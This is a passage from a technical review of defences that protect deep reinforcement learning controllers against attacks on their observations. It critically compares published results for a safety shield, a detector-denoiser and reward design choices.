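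The shield was tested in two ways on 20 controllers, including those for walking robots, a helicopter and an F-16 fighter. The first test ran new searches against the original policy and counted how many of the resulting failures the shield prevented. The second searched for displacements that defeated the policy and shield together, and measured how many fewer it found than against the original policy. The table shows four of the results.

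| Controller | Failures prevented | Reduction under a new search against the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| Humanoid, PPO | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| Ant, DDPG | 94.3% | 93.6% |
| F-16, PPO | 96.4% | 96.7% |

On Hopper and the humanoid, the shield appeared very effective until the attacker searched directly for its weaknesses. Even between ordinary policies, attacks did not always transfer. On Hopper, only 13% of the displacements that defeated a policy trained with A2C also defeated the PPO policy, while 98% of those that defeated the PPO policy also defeated the A2C policy.

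Xiong and colleagues say the shield generalises to unseen attacks, but these attacks came from new runs of the same search, with the same limits on the same state variables. They do not meet even the mildest definition of "unseen", which is a new attack pattern on a trained channel. The study also did not compare the shield with an adversarially trained policy.

The shield changed average reward by only about 6%. However, lowering the detector's threshold so that the backup took over more often made Hopper and the humanoid less safe, because the backup had learned only to return them to states that the original policy could handle. ASGARD's monitor corrects every command, so it doesn't need a separate detector to determine when to switch.

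### A detector that has seen only normal data

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a defence that does not assume a particular attack. Its detector is a variational autoencoder with a memory, trained to reproduce normal sequences of observations. The detector raises an alarm when its output differs from the latest observation by more than a threshold. A second network, the denoiser, then replaces the suspect observation with an estimate of the true one, and the original policy acts on this estimate.

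The denoiser does need examples of attacks, but Xiong, Eappen and colleagues generated them by altering recorded observations, so no robot had to operate under attack during training. They used one attack that changes the policy's action as much as possible and another that leads the policy to an action with a low critic value. They tested the defence on these and on two unseen attacks. In one, a trained network chose the false observations. In the other, a planner computed a harmful sequence of actions and chose observations to induce it. Both unseen attacks also altered observations, so the test covers new patterns at the same stage.

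The table gives mean rewards for the PPO policies, calculated from the published scores. The last two columns average the rewards over all four attacks and compare the defence with ATLA adversarial training.

| Robot | No defence, unseen attacks | Defence, trained attacks | Defence, unseen attacks | Defence, all attacks | ATLA, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 232 | 3,092 | 2,910 | 3,001 | 2,192 |
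| Walker2D | 772 | 3,261 | 1,567 | 2,414 | 1,988 |
| HalfCheetah | 554 | 5,167 | 4,121 | 4,644 | 5,104 |
| Ant | 377 | 3,223 | 5,036 | 4,129 | 4,310 |
| Humanoid | 406 | 3,335 | 2,663 | 2,999 | 3,311 |

The defence clearly helped against unseen attacks on all five robots. It helped least on Walker2D, where it raised the score under the planner's attack only from 1,582 to 1,741. No denoiser was trained on the two unseen attacks for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the defence's benefit transferred to them.

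Xiong, Eappen and colleagues report that their defence beat ATLA's average score in six of ten cases. But five of the ten cases used policies trained with TD3, some of which were already much better than ATLA's before any attack. On HalfCheetah, for example, the defended TD3 policy scored 8,935 without an attack, compared with 6,294 for ATLA. ATLA trains with PPO, and in the five cases that used PPO policies, the defence beat ATLA's average only twice. Its lowest score under the four attacks was higher than ATLA's in only one of those five cases.

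Attackers that knew about the detector and denoiser lowered the reward by at most 28%. In many cases the reward rose instead, by as much as 63% on Hopper, which would put the Hopper policy above its score without any attack. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the original attack, so a rise this large means the search failed to find the strongest attack. The defence's worst-case reward is therefore probably lower than these scores suggest.

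### Choosing the reward

Designers can also change the reward used in training. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026) compared four rewards on a simulated process whose output must follow a reference. The learned policy adjusts the settings of a conventional controller rather than commanding the process directly. The conventional controller is either a PID controller, which reacts to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, or a model predictive controller.

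The process has one state x and one command u:

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − h/τ)xₖ + (hK/τ)uₖ

where h is the time step, K is a gain and τ is a time constant that varies. Garcés and colleagues call the system nonlinear, but for any given τ this equation is linear.

With eₖ for the tracking error and Iₖ for the accumulated error, the four rewards are:

- linear: −c|eₖ|
- exponential: −(exp(c|eₖ|) − 1)
- progressive: κ(eₖ₋₁² − eₖ²)
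- Lyapunov: κ(Vₖ₋₁ − Vₖ), where Vₖ = eₖ² + λIₖ².

The constants c, κ and λ are positive. All four versions also penalise large or abruptly changing commands. The last version is named after Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove stability by showing that a quantity such as V keeps falling.

Suppose the error gets stuck at 1. The linear and exponential rewards each impose a constant penalty at every step. The progressive reward gives 0 because the error is not changing, so the controller has little incentive to remove a steady offset. Under the Lyapunov reward, the penalty keeps growing as the error accumulates.

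Two of the attacks inject false data by adding either a growing bias or strong noise to the measurement. The third is a denial-of-service attack, which blocks new measurements so that the controller keeps receiving the last one. All three occur at the observation stage.

Garcés and colleagues rank the Lyapunov reward first for resilience, followed by the exponential, progressive and linear rewards. PPO gave more consistent results than DDPG, and the predictive controller was more resilient than the PID controller but took longer to train. The scores appear only in radar charts, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. The ranking may also depend on the constants chosen for each reward.

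One of the resilience measures is questionable as well. "Adaptive capacity" is

1 − (mean squared error after recovery) / (mean squared error before the attack)

with negative values set to 0. A controller that returns exactly to its earlier accuracy therefore scores 0, the same as one that never recovers. To score well, a controller must become *more* accurate after the attack than it was before.

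The comparison included conventional PID, predictive and adaptive controllers, but no adversarially trained policy. It is also unclear whether the attacks were present during training, so the results can't count as zero-shot transfer. Training each controller once with the attacks and once without, then comparing the tracking errors, would show how much protection the reward provides by itself.
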